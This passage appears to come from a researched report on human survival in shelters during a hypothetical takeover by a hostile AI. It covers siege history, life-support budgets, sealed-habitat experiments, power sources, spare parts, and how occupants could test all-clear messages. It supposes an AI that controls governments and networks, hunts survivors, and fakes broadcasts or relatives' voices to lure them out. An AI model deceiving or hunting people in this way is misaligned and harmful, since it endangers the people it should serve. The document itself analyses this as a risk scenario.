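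If the aim is for somebody to survive, dispersal looks far better, but this assumes that each group's risk of being found is independent of the others'. Suppose the adversary also has a 5% chance each year of a breakthrough that exposes every group at once, such as cheap drones that can recognise people under trees. The chance that anyone survives ten years then falls to 60%, no better than in the bunker, and the average number of survivors falls to about 210.

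The small groups would also be almost defenceless against the dangers bunkers were designed for, because a hut blocks little gamma radiation and doesn't filter the air. A failed harvest or a bad infection could kill all 20 people in a group. Over generations, the groups would have to meet so that people could find partners, which would make them easier to track.

A compromise would be several modest shelters, each with enough water and food for a few months, whose occupants could disperse once the first danger had passed. Azovstal's 36 shelters worked somewhat like this, since people from destroyed bunkers could move to others. But all the shelters were inside the same blockade, so spreading out within the plant did not get anyone more food.

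### Would an AI behave like a human besieger?

The comparison holds best for the people inside. They would need the same air, water and food whatever was outside, and an adversary that understood this could wait at the openings. It could also learn from each attempt to get supplies through, as Russian air defence crews did at Mariupol, and could learn about the shelter from people who knew it.

The comparison is much weaker for the besieger. Soldiers need food, sleep and relief, and an army that surrounds one place cannot use the same troops elsewhere. The War Zone reports that, by a Pentagon estimate, the defenders of Azovstal at one point tied down as many as 12 Russian battalion groups. An AI with its own factories could leave a few cameras and armed machines at each entrance for years using few of its resources. An AI that still relied on human workers and a damaged power grid would face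 choices more like a human commander's, and might give up a search that took too many resources.

Outside help also made a difference in each of these sieges. The Soviet army freed the area around Priest's Grotto, and Ukraine could at least send helicopters to Azovstal. At Adzhimushkay, Soviet troops returned in November 1943, about a year after the Germans had captured the last defenders. If the garrison had had 18 months of supplies and secure water and air, some of them might have been rescued. People hiding from an AI that controlled the whole world would have no friendly army to wait for.

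Negotiating with an AI might also be harder. Most of the civilians who stayed at Azovstal got out alive because Russia had reasons to let them go, including pressure from other countries. Many of them had not trusted earlier Russian offers of safe passage, and an officer in the plant said shelling had continued during one of them. He suggested that the UN, the Red Cross or another third party could guarantee an evacuation. An AI might also prefer a deal to a long siege, especially if it had no particular wish to kill the people inside. But if it already controlled every government and communications network, the people inside could not ask an independent third party to guarantee its promise.

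## Could a shelter make its own food, water, air and power for years?

The more a shelter can store or make for itself, the less often its occupants have to risk going outside. A budget for 100 people shows how much of their needs storage could meet over two weeks, one year and thirty years.

### A budget for 100 people

NASA has unusually careful figures for what people use in a sealed space because it has to launch every kilogram. Its *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) sets a daily average of 3,035 kilocalories of food and a daily minimum of 2.5 litres of water for each astronaut. People in a shelter would mostly be smaller and less active, so this budget uses 2,100 kilocalories a day, a common planning figure for emergency food aid. A year's supply is 766,500 kilocalories per person, about 77 times the ration in a 1960s public shelter.

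The *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (Anderson, Ewert and Keener, 2018) puts an astronaut's food at 0.617 kg a day dry weight, which supplies about 2,800 kilocalories. Someone eating 2,100 kilocalories a day would need about 170 kg a year. Stored grain is about 12% water and needs packaging, so the practical figure is roughly 200 kg per person per year.

Anderson and colleagues also allow each astronaut 0.82 kg of oxygen a day, and each breathes out 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide. These figures are for an active man of 82 kg. Someone living on 2,100 kilocalories a day would use about a quarter less oxygen, so the oxygen allowance has some margin. A NASA logistics presentation (2023) allows 1.75 kg of lithium hydroxide canisters per person per day to absorb the carbon dioxide. Anderson and colleagues allow about 4.5 litres of water a day for drinking, cooking, a toilet flush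 and a very short shower.

Electricity use depends more on the design. The Greenbrier's diesel stock was enough for about a third of a kilowatt (kW) per person. Making oxygen from water takes roughly 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram, which adds about 0.2 kW per person. The budget therefore assumes 0.5 kW per person, or 12 kWh a day, for everything except growing food.

| Supply | Per person per day | 100 people, 2 weeks | 1 year | 30 years |
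|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, dry and packed | 0.55 kg | 0.8 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
| Water, with no recycling | 4.5 kg | 6.3 tonnes | 164 tonnes | 4,900 tonnes |
| Oxygen | 0.82 kg | 1.1 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 900 tonnes |
| Canisters to absorb carbon dioxide | 1.75 kg | 2.5 tonnes | 64 tonnes | 1,900 tonnes |
| Diesel for 12 kWh of electricity | 2.8 kg | 3.9 tonnes | 102 tonnes | 3,100 tonnes |

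Food is the lightest item in the table. Thirty years of bulk food would fit in a room 20 metres square and two metres high, but keeping it edible would be difficult. Anderson and colleagues give a shelf life of 1.5 to 3 years for most of the packaged meals that astronauts eat. Plain wheat, white rice and beans can last for decades if they stay cool, dry and sealed away from oxygen, but cooking oil goes rancid and many vitamins break down. A shelter could therefore store thirty years of calories more easily than thirty years of a healthy diet.

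Air is much harder to store. The occupants get oxygen from outside while the air intake works, but a year in a sealed shelter would use more than 2,000 large steel cylinders of oxygen. A year of water would fit in a tank about the size of a small house, and thirty years would fill two Olympic swimming pools.

A diesel engine also needs air. Generating 50 kW for a year would use about 340 tonnes of oxygen, more than ten times what the 100 people would breathe. A shelter that runs on diesel therefore cannot stay sealed for long, however much fuel it stores. Two weeks of every item is easy to store, and a well-funded builder could store enough for a year if the air intake stays open. Beyond that, or with the intake closed, the shelter has to recycle its air and water and find another source of power.

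### What have sealed systems achieved?

Several projects have kept people alive for months with little or nothing coming in, though none has supplied everything for itself.

| System | People inside | Duration | Made or recycled inside | Brought from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Vanguard-class submarine | 140 | 205 days | Oxygen and fresh water, from seawater | All food |
| International Space Station | Usually 7 | Occupied since 2000 | 98% of water, about half of oxygen | Nearly all food, and spare parts |
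| BIOS-3, Siberia | 3 | 180 days | Nearly all air, most water, up to about half of food | Electricity, dried meat and other food |
| Biosphere 2, Arizona | 8 | 2 years | Water, and about 80% of food | Electricity, and later oxygen |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing | 4 | 370 days | All oxygen and water, 73% of food by dry weight | Electricity, and the rest of the food |

Nuclear submarines use electricity to make oxygen from seawater. The Submarine Force Museum's *How Do Submariners Breathe Underwater* (2022) describes generators that pass 350 to 1,050 amperes through purified water and potassium hydroxide, splitting the water into oxygen and hydrogen. At the highest current, one cell would produce about 7.5 kg of oxygen a day, so 11 cells could supply 100 people. Scrubbers pump air through an amine, a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide and releases it when heated. Other machines burn carbon monoxide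 and stray hydrogen.

The Royal Navy's *HMS Anson* states that the submarine's reactor will not need refuelling for 25 years and that only the food on board limits its range. HMS Vanguard, an older British submarine, returned in April 2026 with a crew of 140 (Royal Navy, 2026). Forces News' *Record-breakers* describes its 205-day patrol as a record. The food stores on these boats were reportedly meant to last three to four months (Navy Leaders, *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record*, 2025). For longer patrols, crews also pack food into unused spaces throughout the boat (Defence Industry Europe, *Royal Navy submarine HMS Vanguard returns after 205-day patrol*). The food that fed 140 people for 205 days would have lasted 100 people about nine and a half months.

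A submarine is a good model for a shelter, except that it has the sea to supply unlimited water, absorb its waste heat and take away its carbon dioxide and hydrogen. A shelter in dry rock would need another source of water and other ways to get rid of the heat and gases.

The International Space Station cannot draw on a sea, so its crew recycles sweat, breath and urine. NASA reports that the station has demonstrated 98% water recovery. The last few percentage points make a large difference. A hundred people using 4.5 litres a day each would lose 16 tonnes of water a year at 90% recovery, but only 3.3 tonnes at 98%.

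A shelter that made oxygen from water would need considerably more than that. Making oxygen for 100 people would use 34 tonnes of water a year. Their bodies would produce about 13 tonnes by digesting dry food, leaving a shortfall of 21 tonnes, or 24 tonnes including the recycling losses. Over thirty years the shelter would need about 730 tonnes of water, far less than the 4,900 tonnes needed without recycling. A secure well could easily supply this. The station reduces the shortfall by recovering about 51% of the oxygen in its carbon dioxide, according to ASME's *Resupply, Recovery, and Removal are Part of LEO Life*, an older article from an engineering society. But it still depends on regular deliveries, and its crew can be home within hours in an emergency.

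### Can people live on what they grow?

Plants can recycle air and water while producing food. Anderson and colleagues report that growing about a quarter of a crew's food by dry weight is enough to regenerate all the crew's water, and growing about half can regenerate all its air.

Soviet scientists came close to this in BIOS-3, a sealed steel building of 315 cubic metres in Krasnoyarsk. In 1972–73 three people lived there for 180 days with algae and crops grown under powerful xenon lamps. The crops renewed the air well, but the crew needed dried meat from outside. They also dried and stored most of their solid waste instead of returning its nutrients to the plants, so each harvest removed minerals that they had to replace from a stockpile.

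Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses and living quarters in the Arizona desert, was far larger, with about 200,000 cubic metres of air. In September 1991 eight people moved in. They grew most of their food in sunlight, but pests and cloudy weather reduced the harvests, and they lost roughly 10% to 20% of their body weight. Power stations outside the complex ran the pumps and cooling.

The oxygen level began to fall almost at once, by an average of about 140 parts per million a day. Over 16 months it dropped from the normal 20.9% to a little over 14%, which gave the crew about as little oxygen as a climber gets at 4,000 metres or higher. They became exhausted and slept badly, and in January 1993 the managers began pumping in oxygen.

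Eight people would have breathed only about a fifth of the roughly 15 tonnes of oxygen that went missing in that time. The builders had filled the farm and wilderness areas with rich soil, and microbes in it used oxygen to break down the organic matter, giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that gas back into oxygen, but much of it first reacted with calcium hydroxide in the building's bare interior concrete, forming calcium carbonate and trapping the oxygen in the walls. Researchers confirmed this by comparing the carbon isotopes in the concrete with those in the air.

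A bunker would contain plenty of concrete, but growing plants in water rather than soil would greatly reduce the problem. Biosphere 2 leaked less than 10% of its air a year. Simulations suggest that in a leakier building, fresh air would have kept replacing the lost oxygen and hidden the decline. A trial of a few weeks would probably have missed it too. Someone who tests a shelter with the vents slightly open might not discover such a fault until they close them in an emergency.

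Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, came closest to a balanced system. The university describes its 370-day run as a world record for duration and closure, with 98.2% of materials recycled. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as developing life support for long stays on the Moon. Two groups of four took turns, and nobody stayed longer than 200 days at a stretch. They grew 35 kinds of plants on 120 square metres of shelving, raised mealworms for protein and fermented their waste.

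The 98.2% figure overstates how independent the system was. Water dominates the average because each person used nearly 19 kg of it a day, all of it recycled, but only about half a kilogram of dry food. The crew imported 27% of their dry food. At that rate, 100 people would need to import about 160 tonnes over thirty years.

Lunar Palace 1 also showed how easily a small ecosystem can become unbalanced. The second group had a higher metabolism than the first and breathed out more carbon dioxide. When the gas built up past about 3,000 parts per million, it slowed the plants' growth, so they removed less of it. The operators restored the balance by changing the lighting hours and slowing the fermentation of waste. In deliberate power cuts of two to four hours, carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 parts per million an hour. At 300 an hour, air that started at 600 would reach 5,000, a level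 that harms plants, in about 15 hours. It would reach 20,000 (2%), the highest level recommended in the 1969 guide to airport shelters, in less than three days.

The volunteers were healthy people aged 24 to 30. A shelter meant to last thirty years would also have children, old people and outbreaks of illness. A failed harvest would be much more serious there because nobody could bring in food from outside.

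### How much power does growing food take?

Lunar Palace 1 used 30 square metres of crops per person to grow 73% of its food, which suggests that growing all of it would take about 40 square metres. A varied menu described by Anderson and colleagues takes 65 square metres per person, 46 of them for soybeans. Soybeans provide fat and protein but yield less than 5 grams of dry food per square metre a day, compared with about 20 for wheat and potatoes.

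Underground crops need lamps. Plant scientists measure light in moles of photons, and many crops do well on about 30 moles per square metre a day. A good modern LED lamp produces around 3 micromoles per joule of electricity. For 40 square metres, then,

30 × 40 ÷ 0.000003 = 400 million joules a day, or about 111 kWh.

That is a constant 4.6 kW per person, or 460 kW for 100 people. Fans, pumps and cooling might add 40%, bringing the total to about 650 kW. Everything else in the budget takes 50 kW.

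Older lamps would make the plan almost hopeless. The growing chambers in Anderson and colleagues' document, based on 1999 technology, use 2.6 kW per square metre, or more than 10 megawatts for a farm of this size. They are designed for nearly three times as much light, but most of the extra power use comes from less efficient lamps.

Even with good LEDs, growing a day's food containing 2.4 kWh of energy takes 111 kWh of light. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat straight away, and the rest becomes heat when people digest the food and microbes break down the stalks. A shelter using 700 kW in total would have to remove about 700 kW of heat, as much as several hundred household electric heaters produce.

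Rock cannot absorb that much heat for long. By a rough calculation, typical rock around a spherical chamber 30 metres across would eventually carry away only about 9 kW if the chamber were 20°C warmer than its surroundings, which is roughly the body heat of the 100 occupants. Removing 700 kW with water that warms by 10°C would take a flow of about 17 litres a second. Any outlet for that much heat would be hard to hide from an adversary with thermal cameras.

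Farming would also take a lot of work and materials. Anderson and colleagues allow about 13 hours of labour per square metre a year. For 4,000 square metres, that is ten hours a week from every occupant, including children, not counting grinding wheat or cooking. They also report an estimate of 90 to 100 kg of fertiliser salts, apparently per year, for each person fed entirely on crops. Without good recycling of waste, a shelter would need a stock of fertiliser about half as heavy as the food the crops replaced.

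Growing all the food makes no sense in a shelter that runs on diesel, because running the farm for a year would burn about 1,300 tonnes of fuel to save 20 tonnes of stored food. Most shelters would do better to store the calories and grow only fresh vegetables. The salad diet in Anderson and colleagues' document needs just 1.35 square metres per person. For 100 people, lighting and cooling that area would take a little over 20 kW, bringing the shelter's total to about 70 kW. The vegetables would supply some of the vitamins that stored food loses, but the shelter would still need machines to renew its air.

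### Which power source could last for decades?

The table below compares what a shelter would need to generate 70 kW, enough to grow fresh vegetables to eat with stored staples, or 700 kW, enough to grow all its food. The figures are rough and assume ordinary equipment and a reasonable site.

| Source | For 70 kW | For 700 kW | Exposed at the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 140 tonnes of fuel a year | 1,400 tonnes a year | Air intake and exhaust |
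| Solar | 2,300 square metres of panels | 2.3 hectares | All the panels |
| Wind | Turbines rated at about 230 kW | About 2.3 megawatts | Towers and blades |
| Hydro, with a 20-metre drop | Half a cubic metre of water a second | 5 cubic metres a second | Usually the intake and outflow |
| Geothermal | About 700 kW of underground heat | About 7 megawatts | Wellheads and cooling equipment |
| Small reactor | Smaller than most designs | Within the range of small designs | Cooling equipment |

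Diesel generators are the easiest power source to install but the hardest to keep running. Fuel can deteriorate within a year or so if water or microbes get into it, although clean, cool storage and regular filtering can preserve it for several years. A typical engine also needs a major overhaul every 10,000 to 30,000 hours. Over thirty years of continuous use, or about 263,000 hours, the crew would have to rebuild it between nine and 26 times or keep several spare engines.

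Solar panels have no moving parts and usually lose less than 1% of their output a year, but their batteries and inverters (the electronics that turn a panel's direct current into alternating current) often need replacing after 10 to 15 years. A shelter would need about 3,400 kWh of batteries to supply 70 kW through two sunless days, and soot from burning cities could dim the sun for much longer. Wind turbines could help in a dark winter, but someone has to climb them to repair gearboxes and blades. An adversary could destroy either system without finding the shelter's door, and the panels or towers would give it a place to start searching.

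Hydropower would suit a refuge inside a mountain with its own stream. Well-built turbines can run for many decades with simple maintenance, and much of the machinery can be underground. But people have to clear branches and silt from the intake, and an enemy upstream could divert the water.

Geothermal power also works day and night without fuel deliveries, but it needs hot rock or water that drillers can reach. Small plants that use moderately hot water turn about a tenth of its heat into electricity, so generating 700 kW would leave more than 6 MW of waste heat. Minerals can clog the pipes, and a failed well pump might be impossible to replace without a rig on the surface.

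A reactor is the only compact power source that could support growing all the food for decades without an exposed collector or a huge fuel store. HMS Anson's 25-year reactor shows that one load of fuel can last almost long enough, but that reactor has the sea for cooling and a shipyard for repairs. On land, the US Navy ran a small reactor at McMurdo Station in Antarctica from 1962 to 1972. It closed the plant early after a coolant leak raised fears of cracked metal, and crews later shipped away thousands of tonnes of contaminated soil and rock. In a sealed shelter, a similar leak could force people out into the danger they were hiding from.

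The best power source depends on how the adversary behaves. If it ignores small settlements, solar panels and a stream would probably be safer and easier to maintain than a reactor. If it searches for survivors, only a buried source has much chance of going unnoticed, and even that would have to release heat, which could be detected.

### Why spare parts may set the limit

A submarine carries enough fuel for 25 years, or more than 40 patrols of record length, but it returns to port much sooner for food, rest and repairs. Analox, a company that makes gas-monitoring equipment, notes that crews of submarines with liquid-amine scrubbers must test the amine often. A newer kind of scrubber uses solid amine, which needs no attention at sea, but someone replaces the beds after each patrol.

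Britain's submarine patrols are long partly because the boats meant to relieve those at sea are stuck in repair, according to UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record-breaking submarine patrols*. Older submarines develop more unexpected faults, and one refit and refuelling overran by four years. The navy is also short of nuclear engineers, and it loses knowledge when experienced sailors leave after exhausting patrols. If a national navy with dockyards and suppliers struggles to keep four of these boats working, 100 people with a storeroom would find it much harder to maintain a reactor.

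A shelter would need to store many kinds of spare parts. Filters clog, and pumps lose their seals and bearings. Even the space station's excellent water recovery system depends on an astronaut changing a bladder in the machine that processes concentrated urine. The sodium lamps in Anderson and colleagues' document last about 20,000 hours, so lamps left on continuously would need replacing 13 times in thirty years. LEDs commonly last 50,000 hours or more before dimming substantially, but they would still need replacing about five times.

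Spares can also deteriorate on the shelf, as rubber hardens, batteries lose capacity and some electronic components dry out. A workshop with a lathe and a 3D printer could make brackets, gears and some pump parts, but not computer chips or oxygen sensors. An AI cut off from chip factories would also use up its stocks.

An example with invented failure rates shows how hard it is to know how many spares to buy. Suppose a shelter depends on 50 kinds of part, each of which fails once every five years on average. Over thirty years, each kind would fail six times on average, but some would fail more often by bad luck. If failures are random and independent, the chances are as follows.

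| Spares of each kind | Chance of having enough of one kind | Chance of having enough of all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | Almost zero |
| 10 | 96% | 11% |
| 12 | 99.1% | 64% |
| 15 | 99.95% | 97% |

Fifteen spares for each of 50 kinds of part, or 750 in all, looks affordable and has a 97% chance of being enough for every kind if parts fail as often as the builder expects. If they fail twice as often, that chance drops to about 0.02%. Running out of one part would not necessarily kill anyone, because people could take parts from less important machines or repair broken ones. But a builder has little evidence about failure rates over thirty years of continuous use, and a bad batch or a flood in the storeroom could ruin every spare of one kind at once.

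Simple designs reduce the problem. A shelter with three identical small pumps can keep working while someone repairs one of them, and the pumps can share spare parts. Hand-operated fans and gravity-fed water tanks give people time when the electronics fail. Complete recycling makes the problem worse, since each machine that removes a reason to go outside adds parts that can break. A secure well with a hand pump might be more useful than a sophisticated water recycler.

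Medicines are harder to replace with simple alternatives. In American military tests, many tablets remained potent for years after their expiry date, but insulin and many liquid medicines deteriorate much sooner. A shelter could store painkillers and some antibiotics for a decade with reasonable confidence. People with diabetes or a transplanted kidney could not count on thirty years of treatment, and very few groups of 100 would have the ingredients and skills to make these drugs.

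The group would also have to replace skilled people as they aged or died. An engineer who entered the shelter at 35 would be 65 after thirty years. The group would need at least two people who could do each essential job, from surgery to repairing the oxygen generators, and would have to train successors on equipment it could not risk breaking. Manuals would help, but people learn to diagnose a strange noise in a pump largely by working beside someone who has heard it before.

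The best way to find out whether a shelter can last is to live in it before it is needed. Residents would discover which parts fail, which tools are missing and whether the air gradually changes, as it did in Biosphere 2. A town could use an underground farm, water plant or workshop every day, and local people would pay for its upkeep and know how to run it. But every resident, supplier and visitor would also know where it was.

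## How would the people inside know when to come out?

However well stocked a shelter is, the people inside eventually have to decide whether to leave. According to the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency's training textbook *Radiological Defense* (1974), accurate measurement was the only satisfactory way to make that decision in a fallout shelter. People hiding from a persistent adversary would most need to know what it would do if they opened the door, and they would have no instrument to measure that.

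### How people were to leave a fallout shelter

Federally stocked shelters had two main kinds of instrument. A survey meter showed the dose rate, and a dosimeter added up the total dose a person had received. The Office of Civil Defense textbook compares them to a car's speedometer and odometer. Monitors took frequent readings in several parts of the shelter, and staff kept a dose record for anyone who went outside on an authorised trip.

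In most fallout areas, a manager with a good shelter was expected to keep everyone's dose below 100 R for the first two weeks. Emergency workers had a limit of 200 R in the first month, then 25 R a week for the next five months. The table below is a shortened version of the textbook's exit rules. Its last column applies the decay formula to a place where the dose rate was 1,000 R/hr one hour after the explosion.

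| Dose rate outside (R/hr) | What people could do | When the example reaches this level |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | Leave only to escape death or serious injury, or to reach a much better shelter a few minutes away | First 7 hours |
| 10 to 100 | Go out for a few minutes, for jobs that cannot wait another day | 7 hours to 2 days |
| 2 to 10 | Go out for less than an hour a day, taking turns at the most essential jobs | 2 to 7 days |
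| 0.5 to 2 | Go out for up to a few hours a day for essential work | 7 to 23 days |
| Under 0.5 | Live normally, but sleep in the shelter | After 23 days |

The manager also had to consider the age of the fallout. A reading of 2 R/hr after one day is much less serious than the same reading after a week, because fresh fallout fades faster. Under the decay formula, someone who lived outdoors from the time of the reading would receive 240 R in the first case and 1,680 R in the second.

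The manager normally waited for clearance from the local control centre, but could use the table if communications failed. People returned to normal life gradually, starting with short trips outside. During these first trips, the manager tried to dissuade anyone who wanted to check on their home or look for relatives. Managers closed their shelters only when local officials told them to.

The occupants could use a survey meter to check whether an official broadcast was mistaken. Taking a reading did not change the radiation or attract more fallout.

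### What a meter cannot measure

People hiding from a hostile AI could use a radio receiver to pick up transmissions, a microphone to detect aircraft, and a camera to see whether anyone was using the roads. But they couldn't tell from this activity whether the AI still intended to harm them, because an AI that had decided to leave people alone might run the same power stations and fly the same drones as one that was hunting them.

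Silence would be no easier to interpret. The AI might be dormant or searching elsewhere, or the people who would have sent an all-clear might be dead.

Messages from outside would also be less trustworthy than in a nuclear war. A false all-clear about fallout would usually have been a mistake, since nobody had much reason to lure people into it. A hostile AI would have reason to send one deliberately, and if it controlled the communications network, it could imitate an official broadcast or a relative's voice.

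Even looking outside could reveal the shelter, since a searcher might notice a camera, an aerial or an open hatch. Listening by radio is safer, but many receivers emit a faint signal. In 1943 a captured British airman falsely told German interrogators that aircraft were finding U-boats by homing in on their radar-warning receivers. German tests confirmed that the receivers gave off some radiation, and the navy ordered crews to stop using them. The aircraft were actually using a new kind of radar that the receivers could not detect. An adversary could gain in the same way by making people in a shelter afraid to use their own instruments.

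### Why Hiroo Onoda did not believe the war was over

Hiroo Onoda, the Japanese officer who hid on the Philippine island of Lubang, received plenty of accurate news that the Second World War had ended. By his own account, he dismissed it as enemy deception until 1974.

Onoda was ordered to surrender under no circumstances, according to Langbart (2023) in *Onoda of the Jungle*. Dash (2015), in *Final straggler*, quotes his superior's promise that the army would come back for him, whether it took three years or five. In *Au nom du Japon*, the French edition of his memoir, Onoda (1974) also recalls being trained in deception, a kind of secret warfare that used every available piece of information to confuse the enemy.

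In 1945, aircraft dropped leaflets with a surrender order from a Japanese general, but Onoda's group decided they were fake. Family letters and photographs followed in 1952, and History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda* reports that he thought these were fake too. When he heard jets during the Korean War, he assumed that Japan was counter-attacking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda, 91, Japan's last WWII holdout* (2014) counts at least four searches, during which relatives appealed to him over loudspeakers.

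Search parties also left Japanese newspapers for Onoda, but he saw them as proof that Japan had not lost. He believed the Japanese would fight to the last person, so a defeated Japan would have had nobody left to print newspapers. He and his companion Kinshichi Kozuka had a radio, and thought the Americans were editing Japanese programmes and rebroadcasting them almost live. Onoda admired the skill this must take, since a single mistake would expose the deception.

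Some of these explanations were reasonable on their own, because armies do forge leaflets and force prisoners to make appeals. But if Onoda was certain that Japan would never surrender while one Japanese person was alive, no evidence of a surrender could have changed his mind.

Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old college drop-out who went looking for Onoda alone in February 1974, finally reached him. Onoda watched Suzuki from the edge of the forest, checked that nobody else was nearby and then confronted him. He later wrote that he might have shot Suzuki if he had not been wearing thick woollen socks with sandals, which no islander would have done. The socks and Suzuki's polite Japanese convinced Onoda that Suzuki came from Japan, but Onoda wanted orders from his commanding officer before he would believe that the war was over.

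Suzuki returned in March with Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had given Onoda his instructions in the war, and left a message in a place he and Onoda had agreed on. Onoda still feared a trap. He camouflaged himself with leaves, watched the camp from a hill and waited for dusk, when there would be just enough light to recognise a face and enough darkness to escape. Taniguchi read out an order to cease all military activity. Onoda waited for him to whisper the real orders, which he assumed the major could not give in front of Suzuki. He accepted that Japan had lost only when Taniguchi folded the paper and said nothing more.

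This evidence was not proof either, because the enemy could have captured Taniguchi and forced him to read a false order. According to History Hit, Onoda had explained some earlier appeals the same way. He seems to have believed Taniguchi because he knew him personally and had received his original orders from him.

Onoda's long refusal to come out led to many deaths. Dash reports that Onoda and his companions killed 30 islanders and wounded 100 over three decades. Two of the companions died in gunfights, one in 1954 and the other in 1972.

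Onoda's account may not be honest. His ghostwriter, Tsuda Shin, later wrote that Onoda's explanation of what he knew about Japan's defeat was "full of contradictions". *An Imaginary Hero*, Searching for Onoda's fundraising page for a translation of Tsuda's book, quotes the passage. If Tsuda's suspicions were right, Onoda refused to accept the news rather than misjudged it.

Another Japanese soldier, Shoichi Yokoi, knew by 1952 that the war was over but stayed in his cave on Guam until 1972, partly because he feared that Japan would execute him as a deserter. Telling him only that the fighting had stopped would not have been enough. People hiding from an AI might also believe that it had stopped killing others but still fear what it would do to them.

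### Leaving too early or staying too long

The occupants of a shelter could make the mistake of leaving while the adversary was still hunting, or of staying after it was safe to leave. Leaving too early might kill all of them within days, along with anyone they led the adversary to. Staying too long would use up food and years of life, and could keep a doctor or a farmer from people outside who needed them.

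Suppose the occupants think leaving too early would be ten times as bad as staying an extra year when it was already safe. They should then leave only if safety is more than ten times as likely as danger, which means a probability of safety above about 91%. If food runs low, staying may kill them too, and they may come to see the two mistakes as equally bad. Any probability of safety above 50% would then be enough to justify leaving. The right decision could therefore change from staying in year two to leaving in year twenty, even if they had learned nothing new about the adversary.

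Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the effect of a message on that probability:

odds of safety after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if it is safe ÷ chance of the message if it is dangerous).

The figures in this example are invented. The occupants think there is a 20% chance that it is safe outside, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then hear a radio message telling them to come out. They think that if it were safe, there would be a 60% chance of hearing such a message that year. How much the message changes their estimate depends on how likely a deceiver would be to send the same one.

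| Chance that a deceiver would send the message | Probability of safety after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 14% |

A message saying it is safe to come out gives the occupants good reason to leave if a deceiver probably would not, or could not, send it. If a deceiver would be as likely to send it as a friend would, they learn nothing from it. If a deceiver would be more likely to send it, the message should make them more cautious.

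Repeating a message may add very little evidence. If the deceiver's chance is 30%, ten independent messages would raise the probability of safety from 20% to 99.6%. But if one adversary controls every channel, ten messages may be worth no more than one, and would raise the probability only to about 33%. Onoda was right that many leaflets from one source should not count as separate evidence, but he was wrong to treat every source as the same enemy.

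Receiving no message for a year would also change the estimate. With the same 30% figure, the probability of safety would fall from 20% to 12.5%, because friends would have been more likely than a deceiver to make contact.

How a message arrives can matter as much as its content. An adversary that did not know where people were hiding might broadcast a false all-clear to draw them out. An adversary at the shelter door would already have found them and could block the air intake instead of knocking. A knock is therefore better evidence of safety than a broadcast, but it is not conclusive, because the adversary might want prisoners or an undamaged shelter.

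### Making an all-clear harder to fake

Some physical signs would be hard for an AI to fake. An AI that depended on data centres would need a lot of electricity, and a coil of wire connected to an amplifier can pick up the hum of nearby power lines without transmitting anything. If the hum vanished across a wide area for months, that would be some evidence that the AI was in trouble, because it would have to switch off useful machines to fake this. But the occupants could check only nearby lines, and the AI might still have power elsewhere. A working village would be weaker evidence, since an AI that controlled the economy could easily stage one or might be tolerating the people who lived there.

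A small group has one advantage here, because an AI may not think luring out 100 people is worth an elaborate deception. The more dangerous it thought they were, the more effort it would put into deceiving them.

Before going in, the occupants could also agree on secret codes with people outside. If each message had to include the next four words from a printed list, with each word chosen at random from about 7,800 possibilities, the chance of guessing all four would be less than one in a thousand trillion. People would have to keep the lists away from computers and use each set of words only once. Carter's planners had a similar need when they looked for ways to confirm a presidential successor's identity.

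A correct code would show that the sender had the list, but the sender might be a prisoner. In 1942 German counter-intelligence in the Netherlands captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch agent working for Britain, and made him keep transmitting to London. He left out his security check, an agreed signal that he was free, but London ignored the omission and continued to send agents. The Germans eventually captured more than 50. A shelter would need a rule to disregard any message without the check, and people who would follow it even when they were desperate to leave.

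Dividing a code among several people makes it harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose five people outside each hold a part, and any three parts are enough to reconstruct the code. After some decades, each person has a 50% chance of being alive and free and a 20% chance of having been captured. If their fates are independent, there is a 50% chance that at least three are free to send the all-clear, and a 6% chance that the adversary has captured enough parts to forge it. If two parts were enough, those chances would rise to 81% and 26%.

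Scouts could investigate in person, ideally from a separate site so that nobody could follow them back to the main shelter. Anyone who knows where the shelter is could also reveal it. When one of Onoda's companions, Yuichi Akatsu, surrendered in 1950, he gave the authorities information about the group, which they used to try to help the others. An enemy could have used it to kill them. It would be safer if the scouts never knew the main shelter's exact location and left their reports somewhere its occupants could watch before collecting them.

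The occupants would then have to decide whether to trust the reports. The Office of Civil Defense textbook describes a shelter occupant as delusional if he believes that others inside are working with the enemy. This suspicion might be sensible if an AI could threaten or deceive a scout, but a group that suspected everyone would soon be unable to function.

A few people could also go outside first, with more following if nothing happens. With fallout, the first group's radiation doses are a good guide to the risk for the next group. But an intelligent adversary could spare the first group to draw the others out.

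Suppose the occupants again start with a 20% estimate of safety, and that a hunting adversary that attacked at the first opportunity would have a 50% chance of killing the scouts each month. If any hunting adversary would attack this way, six quiet months would raise the probability of safety to 94%. But if there is a 10% chance that a hunting adversary would wait for everyone to come out, six quiet months would raise it to only 69%, and no number of quiet months could raise it above about 71%.

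A gradual exit is still better than sending everyone out at once, because a mistake might not kill everyone. This works only if the adversary could not find the people inside by capturing those outside. If the people inside stayed hidden for a few more years, the group would also have to maintain two sites, with fewer people left to run the main one.

### What would they come out to?

After a year underground, most people could resume something like their old lives if their towns still worked. After thirty years, a group that had no children in the shelter might be too old to found a lasting community, even if leaving was completely safe.

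Conservation biologists have a rule of thumb that an isolated population needs an effective size of about 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. Some argue that both figures should be doubled. Effective size is usually well below the headcount, because some people have no children and others have many. In each generation, a population loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety, where N is its effective size. If N is 50, the loss is 1% a generation, or about 10% over ten generations. A thirty-year stay is only about one generation, so inbreeding would matter much more if a small group stayed isolated for generations after leaving the shelter.

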